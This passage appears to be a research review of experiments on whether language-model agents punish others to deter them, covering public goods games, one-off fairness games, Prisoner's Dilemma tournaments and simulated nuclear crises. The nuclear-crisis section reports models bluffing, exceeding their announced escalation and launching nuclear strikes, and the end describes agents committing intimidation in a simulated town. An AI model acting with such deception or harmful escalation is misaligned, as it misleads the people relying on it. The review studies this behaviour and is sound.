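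The agents' stated reasons show some grasp of deterrence but some trouble judging how much to punish. A Qwen agent considered punishing a player who had contributed 10 tokens when the average was 13. It decided to wait because spending 10 tokens to remove 30 wasn't worthwhile. But withholding those three tokens had gained the player only 1.8, so a single punishment token would have been enough to outweigh that gain. A DeepSeek agent facing a similar player judged that spending one token to remove three was "a worthwhile investment". One token is about the right penalty for so small an offence, though Madmoun and Lahlou present this decision as a rule applied too rigidly. A Mixtral agent held back because punishment might start a cycle of retaliation, which is one of Oliver's reasons for punishing sparingly.

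Unlike Teo's agents, these agents often stopped contributing in the last round. One said this was because there would be no more opportunities for cooperation or punishment, but the others could still punish it after seeing its final contribution. It may have reasoned that nobody would pay to punish with nothing left to gain, or it may have forgotten the punishment stage. The paper doesn't report how much these agents punished in the last round, which would be the best evidence of whether they punished to deter.

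Madmoun and Lahlou also tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview with the pot multiplied by four. In a group of four, each contributed token then returns exactly one token to its contributor, so free riding gains nothing and even one punishment token makes it a loss. Without messages, the agents didn't cooperate at all and earned 192.1 tokens. If the game lasted ten rounds, each agent spent only about two tokens on punishment. With one-word messages, they cooperated fully. The length of these games is uncertain, because ten rounds of full cooperation should have earned 800 tokens and the paper reports 480. If the figures for the games without messages are right, these models passed up a chance to discourage free riding with very few tokens.

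### Punishing those who punish

*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024), an early experiment on second-order free riding, adapted a game that the political scientist Robert Axelrod devised in 1986. Seven GPT-4 agents each took a test worth about 50 points or cheated to gain about 30 more. Everyone then learned who had cheated, and during a discussion any agent could give up 20 points to take 90 from another. With these payoffs, cheating lowers an agent's expected score once the chance of punishment exceeds one in three.

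The prompts gave each agent levels of vengefulness and boldness out of seven. Agents punished most when both were high and rarely when either was low. This is better evidence that they followed their assigned characters than that they wanted to deter cheating. In some discussions among bold and vengeful agents, nobody punished anyone, which Horiguchi and colleagues attribute to the agents keeping one another in check. The lack of punishment is consistent with deterrence, but also with the agents having no interest in punishing.

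In two of the ten discussions that Horiguchi and colleagues describe, almost everyone cheated, and agents punished those who had punished cheating. Anagnou and Salge describe these two runs in the same way. In two other discussions, one cheat retaliated on behalf of another. Horiguchi and colleagues report that the agents developed metanorms, such as a norm of punishing those who fail to punish cheats. These events are closer to the reverse of a metanorm in Axelrod's sense, because agents were punished for enforcing the rule rather than for leaving enforcement to others.

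*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) includes agents that punish both offenders and those who let offences pass. The agents split restaurant bills and could order a cheap meal or an expensive one at the group's expense. Explicit punishment helped cooperation spread, but the prompts told the punishing agents to do so. The experiment therefore shows what happens when agents punish, not whether they would choose to.

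### From small models to frontier models

Small open models are useful for this research because they are cheap to run and fully under researchers' control. Bin Tareaf could run 9,115 simulations across several games, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one game with o1-preview. Agents running on small models repeatedly gave up some of their own payoff to punish others, but this didn't raise contributions, which shows that a model can be willing to punish without being good at deterrence. A model with a higher punish-to-reward ratio than Llama's or GPT-4o's therefore wouldn't necessarily understand deterrence any better.

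These results are a poor guide to what frontier models do. Bin Tareaf makes no claim about frontier models, switched off the Qwen3 models' thinking mode, and had too few public goods games from the only reasoning model to analyse it. In Teo's experiment, only the largest model broke the pattern by punishing low contributors, so we can't assume that even larger models would punish as the small ones did. Teo also cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which more capable models did defect in a known last round. In an evolving donor game that Anagnou and Salge cite, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained from punishing sparingly, while Gemini agents lost resources by punishing too much.

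At least one larger model responds to a punishment stage much as people do. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams, with every agent learning from the team's joint reward. They tested it in a public goods game at several points during training. Agents contributed 94–97% of their endowments when the game included a punishment stage. Without one, contributions fell from 81% to 31% during training and then only partly recovered. The model's training was unusual, and high contributions alone can't show whether its agents would punish a free rider or only expected that others would.

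## One-off decisions to punish unfairness

In a repeated public goods game, an agent that punishes to deter and one that follows a rule of fairness would punish much the same players, but one-off games help to distinguish them. If two strangers interact anonymously and only once, the punisher can't benefit from the other's later behaviour, so any punishment needs another explanation. Third-party punishment, in which someone the offence didn't harm pays to punish the offender, also rules out revenge for a personal loss.

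One-off games don't rule out deterrence as a motive, because a public-spirited punisher might pay to improve how the offender treats other people later. Crockett and colleagues ruled out this motive by hiding the punishment from the offender, but the studies that gave one-off games to language models did not rule it out.

### Ten models and two kinds of offence

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave ten models two decisions about punishment, 100 times each. In the second-party game, the model and a partner start with 100 points and can each give the other 50, which the experimenter doubles. According to the prompt, the model gave 50 points and the partner gave nothing. In the third-party game, participant B takes 30 points from participant C, who loses 50. In both games, the model can pay six points to remove 30 from the offender, or do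 nothing. The table shows in how many of the 100 trials each model paid.

| Models (without / with reasoning) | Second-party | Third-party |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 13 / 4 | 98 / 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 100 / 74 | 100 / 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 90 / 79 | 95 / 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off / on | 92 / 74 | 97 / 100 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off / on | 96 / 57 | 100 / 59 |

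GPT-4o almost always punished on C's behalf but rarely on its own behalf. It was also lenient in an ultimatum game, where the lowest offer it would accept averaged 10 points out of 100. But the victim is not the only difference between the two punishment games, because B takes something in the game with C, while the partner in the other game only fails to give.

The penalty also removes a larger share of the offender's gain in the third-party game, where it cancels all 30 points that B gained. In the second-party game, the partner saves 50 points by giving nothing and still has 20 of them after the penalty. Neither penalty exceeds the gain, so neither meets Becker's condition for deterrence, even if the offender is certain to be punished.

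These games weren't strictly one-shot, because Li and Shirado deliberately left open whether the interaction would continue and told the models so in the prompts. A model could therefore have punished with later rounds in mind.

The models' own behaviour makes this less likely. In the same study, DeepSeek-V3 contributed to a public good in only 23 of 100 trials and cooperated in a Prisoner's Dilemma in three, yet in 90 trials it punished a partner who gave nothing. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in either game and punished in 79 trials. A cynical agent might free ride and still punish others to make them contribute, but only if it expected further rounds with them. A rule that selfishness deserves a penalty seems to explain the results better, particularly when the prompt explicitly describes the offence.

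The paper's abstract states that reasoning models consistently reduce norm enforcement, but the table supports this only for the second-party game. In the third-party game, reasoning reduced punishment in the OpenAI, Google and Qwen models and slightly increased it in the DeepSeek and Claude models. The Claude and Qwen results are more informative because Li and Shirado tested the same model with thinking on and off. Thinking cut Qwen's third-party punishment from 100 trials to 59 but raised Claude's from 97 to 100, so it's hard to see a general effect of reasoning in this game.

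A result of 98 out of 100 also means less for a model than it would for people, because it shows that GPT-4o answers one prompt consistently, not that it would answer a reworded one the same way. The punishing option always came first, and Li and Shirado recommend randomising the order in future. A preference for the first option can't explain all the results, though, since GPT-4o rejected that option in 87 of the second-party trials.

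### Punishing the slightest inequality

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, ran a properly one-shot game, telling participants that every trial involved new, unrelated players. One player split 30 points with another and kept between 15 and 20 of them. An observer with 10 points then decided whether to pay a set price, from zero to nine points, to reduce the splitter's earnings to zero. The recipient's share stayed the same either way. Each observer judged 60 combinations of split and price.

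The researchers compared 4,068 agents with 1,159 people, 1,017 in the main study and 142 in a follow-up. The agents were 1,017 copies each of GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each copy received the age, gender and psychological test scores of one person in the main study.

All four models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the price rose. The models mostly switched from accepting to punishing as soon as the split moved from 15:15 to 16:14, and further inequality changed little. Price generally affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishment cost more. At the extreme, an agent could spend nine of its ten points to take 16 from someone who had kept one point more than an equal share.

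Liu and colleagues suggest that the language models default to a learned rule, "punish unfairness", and hardly adjust it to the circumstances. Consistent with this, a statistical model given the split, the price and the observer's reported emotions correctly predicted about 77% of people's decisions and 88% to 99% of the language models' decisions.

People punished less when the price was higher, even though they had very little at stake. Nine points were worth 0.09 yuan, or little more than one US cent. All four models responded to price less than people did, and having no real money at stake may not fully explain the difference. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded to price more than the other two.

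The game is a limited test of deterrence because observers could choose only between total loss and no penalty. Removing a little more than one point would be enough to deter a 16:14 split, but we can't tell whether the models would have chosen a lighter punishment for a smaller offence.

*Outraged AI* didn't include GPT-4o, but a partly overlapping team tested it in a very similar game in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The study compared 54 people with five models, each run as 104 agents with invented personas that specified traits such as income and level of empathy. GPT-4o punished about as often as people on average, but more often when the split was very unequal. DeepSeek-V3 punished unequal splits with little regard to what it cost them. Qwen2.5-7B rarely punished, so not all language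 models readily punish strangers.

### What a reported emotion can show

Liu and colleagues also asked the observers how they felt after seeing the split and again after deciding. Observers answered with two numbers from −100 to +100, one for how pleasant the feeling was and one for how intense. All four models reported more negative feelings about unfair splits than people did. In people and in every model except GPT-3.5, reported feelings improved more after punishing than after accepting.

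Like an agent's written justifications, these reports alone are weak evidence of motive. A model could write "−70" and then "punish" because angry people in its training text often punish, without any anger leading to the decision. The description of the prompts also suggests that the models already knew the choice they faced and its price when they reported their first feeling. If so, a model may have fitted the reported feeling to a decision it was already likely to make.

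The researchers therefore ran the game again without the questions about emotion. Both people and models punished less, so asking about feelings increases punishment. The effect was larger in GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 than in people, and about the same in o3-mini.

Liu and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the models use emotion to guide decisions, and think it rules out a pattern inherited from training text. That seems too strong. A model's next words depend on what it has already written, so an angry report can make punishment more likely even if no emotion-like state preceded it. The question itself may also hint that the situation calls for outrage. To test whether any extra task would have the same effect on people, the researchers had some participants solve sums on an identical grid, and this did not have the effect. They report no such result for the models.

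The emotional pattern may come partly from playing an assigned character. Each persona included test scores for how strongly a person reacts to witnessing injustice and how emotionally reactive the person is, and agents without personas behaved less like people.

Researchers would have to look inside a model to find out whether something like an emotion affects its choices. Liu and colleagues propose this as future work, using tools that search a model's internal activity for patterns linked to emotion. Finding such a pattern before the model reports any emotion, and reducing punishment by suppressing it, would be much better evidence.

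The experiment is still useful for studying deterrence, whatever we think about machine emotions. Asking an observer how it feels doesn't change the price of punishing, the offence or anybody's future behaviour, so an agent that punished only to deter would make the same decision with or without the question. But the question affected the decisions of both the models and the people.

### The same models in a repeated game

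GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 punished unfairness in one-off games but used rewards far more than punishment in the repeated game run by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. We would expect the opposite from an agent that punishes to deter, since punishment could have raised later contributions over the repeated game's 15 rounds. In the one-off games, DeepSeek-V3 punished nearly every unequal split between strangers it would never meet again. GPT-4o punished strangers about as often as people did, and it punished in 98 of Li and Shirado's 100 third-party trials. In the repeated game, the ratio of punishments to rewards was 0.05 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.00 for GPT-4o.

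This comparison is an inference across studies, because no experiment tested the same model in both situations while keeping everything else the same. The models may also differ, since *Outraged AI* used a version of DeepSeek-V3 that came out in late March 2025, after Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had finished their games.

The contrast is also weaker for DeepSeek-V3 than its ratio suggests. Its agents each spent about 0.7 punishment tokens per round, by the earlier estimate from payoffs, and about 23% of their contributions were below 15 tokens. If all the punishment went to those contributions, each received about three punishment tokens, which is enough to outweigh the gain from withholding 11 tokens. DeepSeek-V3's ratio may be low because its agents gave so many rewards, not because they tolerated low contributions. This explanation doesn't work for GPT-4o, whose agents spent almost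 nothing on punishment.

#### Too few offenders

In one-off games, all or nearly all trials have an offender, whereas no agent running on either model contributed five tokens or fewer in the repeated game. This could explain much of the difference, and it would also fit the results for the Qwen3 models. Qwen3-30B, with thinking off, punished in nearly all of Li and Shirado's trials, while two smaller Qwen3 models never punished in the uniform groups of *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*.

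It doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's behaviour, since nearly half of its agents' contributions were between 6 and 14 tokens. If GPT-4o punished every departure from equality, some of those agents should have lost tokens.

Li and Shirado also created groups that did contain free riders by having GPT-4o and o1 play a public goods game together for ten rounds, without sanctions. GPT-4o cooperated at first but less and less over time, especially in groups with more o1 agents, so it did respond to free riding. Adding rewards and punishments to these mixed groups would show whether GPT-4o would pay to stop free riding instead of joining in.

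#### No option to reward

A model in the one-off games can express disapproval only by punishing, while in the repeated game it can also withhold a reward. Most of the models in Bin Tareaf's repeated game without rewards paid to punish, so the option to withhold a reward probably affects whether models punish.

But that benchmark didn't test GPT-4o. In Madmoun and Lahlou's game without rewards, OpenAI's models, including GPT-4o, seem to have punished very little, so GPT-4o's restraint probably has some other cause as well. A one-off game in which the observer could either punish B or compensate C would more directly test the effect of having an alternative to punishment.

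#### A rule about taking

A fairness rule would explain the jump at 16:14, the weak response to price, and DeepSeek-V3's willingness to punish conduct it often chose itself. But a fairness rule alone also predicts punishment in the repeated game, at least of the agents who contributed least.

The rule may depend on how the situation is presented. In the third-party game, one participant takes points from another, whereas a low contributor in a public goods game only gives less than others. GPT-4o rarely punished a partner who gave nothing, even when it had no option to reward, and giving nothing is much closer to free riding than taking points is. So whether GPT-4o punishes may depend on whether someone took points or failed to give them, rather than on whether the game is one-off or repeated. It may also depend on whether GPT-4o is defending somebody else or itself, and Li and Shirado's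 two games can't separate these explanations. DeepSeek-V3 punished both offences, so it doesn't seem to draw either distinction.

#### The form of the question

The prompts also require different kinds of answer. Li and Shirado describe one offence and ask for a choice between two options. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ask for a list of punishments and a list of rewards, and an agent can leave the first list empty and still give a valid answer. Punishing takes more initiative in their setup, since the agent has to decide that an offence has occurred, pick a target and choose an amount.

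The word "punishment" is a less likely cause. Li and Shirado worded their options only in terms of removing points, and in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* the name of a sanction had no consistent effect on contributions.

A general aversion to harming others now looks like the weakest explanation for why the models reward in the repeated game, because both will pay to hurt a stranger when they have nothing to gain from it. The most plausible explanation is that they punish an offence when the prompt presents it clearly and otherwise reward, and that GPT-4o doesn't count a modest contribution as an offence. This explanation doesn't involve deterrence, but the evidence doesn't rule out deterrence as an additional motive.

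### Changing only the future

A cleaner test keeps the offence and the options the same and changes only whether the parties will meet again. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, ran this test on OpenAI's GPT-3 models and an older system, UnifiedQA. They collected short stories in which somebody breaks an agreement or harms another person without justification, such as a knight who disobeys the ruler he swore to obey. The model chose a harsh, proportionate or lenient punishment. Some prompts described the relationship as a single encounter, some described it as continuing indefinitely, and some didn't mention the future.

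The description of the future made no significant difference overall in these stories or in the other games the researchers tried. The largest GPT-3 model had some knowledge of strategy, because it cooperated much less in a Prisoner's Dilemma when the researchers told it to act as a game theorist, but it apparently didn't use that knowledge without being told to.

This is only modest evidence against deterrence as a motive in those models. The punishments cost the model nothing, so it had no reason to save them for cases where they would do some good. A proportionate punishment also makes sense in both versions of the story, whether the aim is deterrence or retribution. The models are also several generations old. Researchers could cheaply repeat the test with current models, this time charging for punishment and offering a reward as an alternative.

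## How models reason about retaliation and threats

The GPT-3 models that Chan and colleagues tested seemed unaffected by whether two parties would meet again, but some newer models play differently when a game is likely to end soon. Researchers have collected tens of thousands of explanations that models wrote as they chose their moves, so we can compare what models write about retaliation with how they play.

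Most of this evidence comes from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where players punish one another by defecting, which doesn't lower their own payoff in that round. The game can therefore show how a model behaves when others could punish it, but not whether it would give up some of its own payoff to punish them. A player who responds to deterrence should cooperate as long as the later losses from defecting would exceed the immediate gain, and defect when too few rounds remain for that to be true.

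### Games that end sooner

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments in which language models played one another and simple programmed strategies such as tit-for-tat. In each round, two cooperators earned 3 points each and two defectors earned 1 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator 0. Each match had a fixed probability of ending after each round. The prompt stated this probability and instructed the models to maximise their total score and give their reasoning before each move. After each phase of a tournament, successful players gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them.

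Against grim trigger, a defector gains 2 points once and loses 2 in every later round. Cooperation therefore pays only if a player can expect at least one more round, which means a chance of ending of 50% or less. The tournaments used chances on both sides of that line:

| Chance of ending after each round | Average rounds | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o-mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
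| 10% | 10 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 4 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 1.3 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini cooperated less as matches became shorter on average, and almost stopped once cooperation no longer benefited it. It wasn't mainly reacting to hostile opponents, because when matches last 1.3 rounds on average, about three quarters of all moves are opening moves, made before the opponent has done anything.

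GPT-4o-mini cooperated even more in the shortest games, which Payne and Alloui-Cros find puzzling. Opening moves make up a larger share of short games, which could explain most of the rise. In those games GPT-4o-mini never defected first, and after an opponent exploited it, it cooperated about as rarely as in the long games (17% of the time, compared with 16%). So it probably didn't adjust its strategy to the shorter games. As a result, it died out by the third phase, while Gemini grew from two of the 24 players to 16.

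Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify a tenth of the 31,949 explanations. Among explanations from the shortest games on which the two classifiers agreed, 146 of Gemini's 148 mentioned the horizon, compared with three of GPT-4o-mini's ten. In one of those three, GPT-4o-mini noted the 75% chance that the game would end but wrongly concluded that it should cooperate, because this could "foster trust" if the game went on.

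### Retaliation and forgiveness

Early studies found some models quick to forgive. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had three models play 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a set probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 forgave readily and seldom retaliated if the opponent defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 rarely forgave, and cooperated fully only with an opponent that never defected. A random opponent doesn't respond to retaliation, so the best policy against one is to defect throughout, and these games can't show whether a model retaliates to deter.

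In one tournament run by Payne and Alloui-Cros, three language models played against one another, a random player and a program that tried to infer its opponent's strategy. Each match had a 10% chance of ending after each round. The second and third columns below show how often each model cooperated after particular outcomes. From those rates we can estimate how many points an opponent would earn by defecting in every round of an average match. Steady cooperation would earn it about 30 points.

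| | After being exploited | After both defected | Points for constant defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 62.6% | 39.7% | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.3% | 16.3% | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 15.1% | 19 |

At these rates, Gemini and GPT-4o-mini retaliated enough to deter a constant defector, and Claude 3 Haiku did not. The estimate probably understates Claude's deterrence, because the rates average over all opponents and a model that sees the whole match might retaliate more against an opponent that never cooperates. Claude's leniency didn't hurt its results much. It ended the tournament with five copies, against six for Gemini and three for GPT-4o-mini.

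Newer Claude models forgive far less. Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected, which is close to tit-for-tat. Gemini 3 Pro's rates were 77.5% and 2.8%. So a model can be highly cooperative and still retaliate almost every time its opponent defects. But tit-for-tat is the most famous strategy in the literature on this game, so a model that plays it may only be repeating what it has read.

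Affonso found that Llama-3.3-70B cooperated more often after defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%), so its opponents had, if anything, a reason to defect. The same model gave the most rewards in the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, where we couldn't tell whether it would have withheld them from a free rider. Affonso's result is a reason to doubt that it would have. It also shows how poorly behavior in one game predicts behavior in another, because the model cooperated almost fully in Guzman Piedrahita's experiment.

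### The last round

Affonso told the models how many rounds a game would last, so they could know when retaliation was no longer possible. In the ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time up to the ninth. Neither it nor Gemini 3.1 Pro ever cooperated in the tenth. People usually still cooperate 10–20% of the time when they know a round is the last.

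The Gemini models defected as soon as the threat of retaliation was gone, which is good evidence that they respond to it. This doesn't show that they reason backwards from the end, because if they did, they would have defected from the first round. Affonso suggests that the models were building a reputation to exploit it at the end.

A simpler explanation is that the frontier models in this study played only against fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. With the payoffs of the standard version, a player facing tit-for-tat earns 32 points over ten rounds by defecting only in the last, and 30 by either defecting in the last two or always cooperating. Defecting only in the last round, as Gemini did, is therefore the best reply to such an opponent, and finding it takes only one step of foresight. To learn whether the models can look further ahead, researchers would need to test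 them against opponents that also defect at the end.

Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 started out cooperating 99–100% of the time and still cooperated about 57% of the time in the last round. The decline may have little to do with the end of the game. These models retaliate, so by round ten they would be defecting against every opponent that had begun to defect and cooperating with most of the rest. Affonso thinks they may value cooperation for its own sake, as their frequent references to fairness suggest, but can't rule out that they fail to consider that defection in the last round can't be punished. Either way, an opponent could safely exploit them in that round. Each frontier model played each opponent only once per game, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

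Models seem to differ in how well they use the knowledge of when a game will end. The small models in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* mostly played as before in an announced last round. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large defected more towards the end of ten-round games. But the models' cooperation also changed when the experimenters multiplied every payoff by the same number, which doesn't change the best choice for a player who wants points. Switching between English and Vietnamese sometimes affected behaviour as much as switching models did. A model that worked out the incentives each time should have been less affected by the payoff scale and the language.

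### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated crises between two nuclear powers in which models could announce what they would do, unlike players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash led each side. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, then chose a public signal of what it intended to do and an action. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the signal, so a model could bluff or strike harder than it had announced.

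We can measure a model's honesty without relying on self-reports by comparing its signals with its actions. GPT-5.2's actions roughly matched its signals 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. Claude was honest about small moves (84%), but it went further than it had signalled in 70% of its moderately escalatory actions and 60% of its most extreme ones. Its opponents did not adjust to this pattern, although it was visible in their record of recent turns.

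According to the detailed description of the procedure, each side saw the other's signal only on the following turn, together with the action. Announcing an immediate strike therefore couldn't deter the other side, because the strike had already happened by the time the other side saw the announcement. Only a conditional threat about later turns could deter the other side.

#### Why threats seldom worked

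The models often wrote about credibility, and Claude mentioned it about nine times per game. Yet opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions for which Payne could observe a response, and after 18% of actual nuclear strikes or more extreme steps. Payne concludes that the models treated nuclear weapons as tools of compellence, Schelling's word for making someone do something, which Schelling thought was harder than deterring them.

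The rules of the game also explain much of the low rate. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap in escalation, and a side with enough territory won. A side that backed down therefore lost territory immediately. In some scenarios, leaders were also warned that their allies would desert them if they backed down. Schelling's reasoning about threats and promises implies that a threat should fail under these conditions, because complying brings no relief. Escalating in return was often sensible, so we can't conclude from the 25% figure that the models misunderstood deterrence.

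The references to credibility are also less spontaneous than Payne suggests, because the prompts required each model to rate its own and its opponent's credibility judgement every turn. Similarly, Gemini described its unpredictability as a strategic asset, one of Schelling's best-known ideas, but the instructions for one of the two leaders already described him as unpredictable. Those instructions don't fully explain this, because GPT-5.2 also played that leader and never presented unpredictability as a strategy.

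#### A reputation for restraint

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when the scenario set no deadline. It both signalled and showed restraint, and opponents learned that they could push it. Claude wrote of GPT-5.2 that "their own repeated de-escalation undermines their deterrent threats", and acting on this principle of deterrence helped Claude win all three of their games without a deadline.

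When scenarios had a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six of eight games, and the median of its most extreme action per game rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. In one 20-turn game it held back for 18 turns, at one point threatening a nuclear attack but carrying out a conventional one. Just before GPT-5.2's move on turn 19, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2 didn't follow through on its threats and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out war.

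Payne interprets this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation. We would expect this from a player who looks ahead, because a reputation for restraint loses its value when there are no more turns. But GPT-5.2's signal on turn 19 matched the action it chose, so it doesn't seem to have tried to deceive Gemini then. It may simply have realised that it was about to lose.

The scenarios with a deadline differed in other ways too. In one, whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another, defeat would destroy the regime. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario. The best evidence that the deadline itself mattered comes from a contest over mineral deposits, with no threat to national survival, in which whoever held more territory on turn 15 took everything. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both of its games there and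 won both.

Models that could explain deterrence still applied it badly. In one game, Claude was close to winning on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. But GPT-5.2 was about to lose everything, so it had very little reason to hold back. It escalated and won. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but then predicted only a threat.

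We should be careful about inferring a fixed character from these games, because there were few of them and models can be inconsistent. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, the same questions about nuclear crises five times each, shuffling the order of the answer options. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions.

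### Whether the explanations drive the moves

Payne and Alloui-Cros think that models' explanations drive their moves. If the explanations only justified moves already chosen, we could learn little from them about why a model retaliated or held back. Their best evidence is a mistake Gemini made in the tournament where each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round. Gemini once wrote that it expected the match to last four rounds, when the correct figure is 1.33. Four would be right for a 25% chance of ending, so Gemini seems to have confused the chance of stopping with the chance of going on. It then argued that a game of several rounds made trust worth building, and cooperated.

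Gemini mentioned the horizon in 146 of the classified explanations from that tournament, and this is the only one of them that led to cooperation. The move made sense only under Gemini's mistaken description of the game. If Gemini had decided first and explained afterwards, it's hard to see why this error would turn up with this unusual move. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that Gemini would probably have defected if it had done the sum correctly.

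They found a similar case with GPT-4o-mini, which wrote that both players had always cooperated when its opponent had just defected, and then cooperated. If it had chosen its move from the true record and invented a reason afterward, it would more likely have retaliated.

These cases are suggestive, but Gemini may already have been inclined to cooperate. Language models choose their words partly at random, so it may have settled on an expected length of four rounds because that number supported cooperation. In the same explanation, Gemini also praises tit-for-tat for its record in repeated games, so remembered advice may have contributed to its choice as much as the miscalculation did.

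Payne and Alloui-Cros also report that after a defection, GPT-4o-mini retaliated 76% of the time if its explanation discussed the opponent's strategy, and never if it didn't. They take this as a sign that thinking about the opponent makes deterrence possible. But the correlation follows partly from how the explanations were classified. One of the two classifiers counted any explanation that depended on the opponent's past moves as discussing the opponent's strategy, and a model can hardly explain retaliation without mentioning the move it is retaliating against.

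A better test is to change the reasoning and see whether the action changes. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with a small reasoning model that had to navigate a grid with a locked door. When they replaced its reasoning with text from a different decision, its moves followed the new text. So written reasoning can cause an action, at least in this model.

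They also stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and forced it to choose. Its preferred move typically settled about halfway through, and almost always before the model stated a decision. In the second half, the model was therefore often defending a choice it had already made. The first half seemed to matter, since the preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. The task involved no other players, and we don't know whether the much shorter explanations in the tournaments work the same way. If a model thinks privately before it writes its explanation, it may already have chosen its move when it starts writing.

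The nuclear simulation was meant to avoid this problem by making models write their assessment and forecast before choosing an action. This order lets the reasoning shape the action but doesn't guarantee that it will. Payne notes that in the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately and then carried on as before. At one point it wrote that its awareness was "not yet translating into strong corrective mechanisms".

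Models' internal activity can also contain more accurate information than their answers. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained simple statistical tools to read information from the internal activity of three open models during games with hidden information. In four of five tests, these readings were more accurate than the models' own answers about details such as an opponent's strategy or cards. The models also used the information poorly, and in about 95% of games they would have earned more by acting on it in the best way. An agent may therefore have predicted how others will react to a punishment without ever mentioning deterrence, or may explain deterrence well without acting on it.

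### Foresight or recall

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models couldn't have played the tournaments from memory, because the opponents included other language models and nobody knew when a match would end. They add that Gemini and GPT-4o-mini were presumably trained on the same literature but played very differently. These points make it unlikely that the models were copying particular games, but they could still have been applying general lessons from their training data. "Defect when the game is nearly over" and "cooperate to build trust" are both standard advice, and differences in training could lead different models to favour different advice.

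GPT-4o-mini seems to have recalled the advice about trust rather than understood it, because it repeated the advice in games too short for trust to be worthwhile. The fluent writing about credibility by the models in the nuclear scenarios is weak evidence of understanding because it may also be recall. Their training data very likely included Schelling and many discussions of his work.

The Gemini models provide the strongest evidence of real sensitivity to the future. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to a stated probability, its successors defected exactly when retaliation became impossible, and in the one known case where a model mistook the horizon, it made the move that its mistake would justify. A memorised rule about short games could still produce all of this. The tournaments tried only three probabilities, far enough apart that a model could tell them apart with only a rough sense of "long"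 and "short".

Changing the payoffs would separate the two explanations. If defecting against a cooperator earned 3.5 points instead of 5, a player would gain only half a point by defecting, but grim trigger would still take away 2 points in every later round. Even with a 75% chance that the game ends after each round, the expected loss is about 0.67 points, so cooperating earns more. A model that compares future losses with the immediate gain should start cooperating in these very short games, while one that has only learned to defect in short games should keep defecting. Researchers could also change Gemini's figure of four rounds to the correct 1.33 partway through its explanation, then let it finish and see whether it still cooperates.

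## How sanctioned agents respond in simulated and live agent societies

Punishment can deter an agent only if the agent responds to it. In the last section's games, some models changed their play once nobody could retaliate. Simulated societies and a live social network show what agents do after others have reported, fined or criticised them. So far, agents seem to respond more to statements about punishment in their instructions than to punishment itself.

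### Crime in a simulated town

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, simulated a town of ten agents that used the same Grok model but had different written profiles. Each agent took one turn per game hour, in which it could work, talk, vote or commit a crime. Most crimes were intimidation, which earned the offender 80 points of Influence, a score that affected its pay. Victims and witnesses could report a crime, and the simulation penalised the offender immediately if the report was proven.

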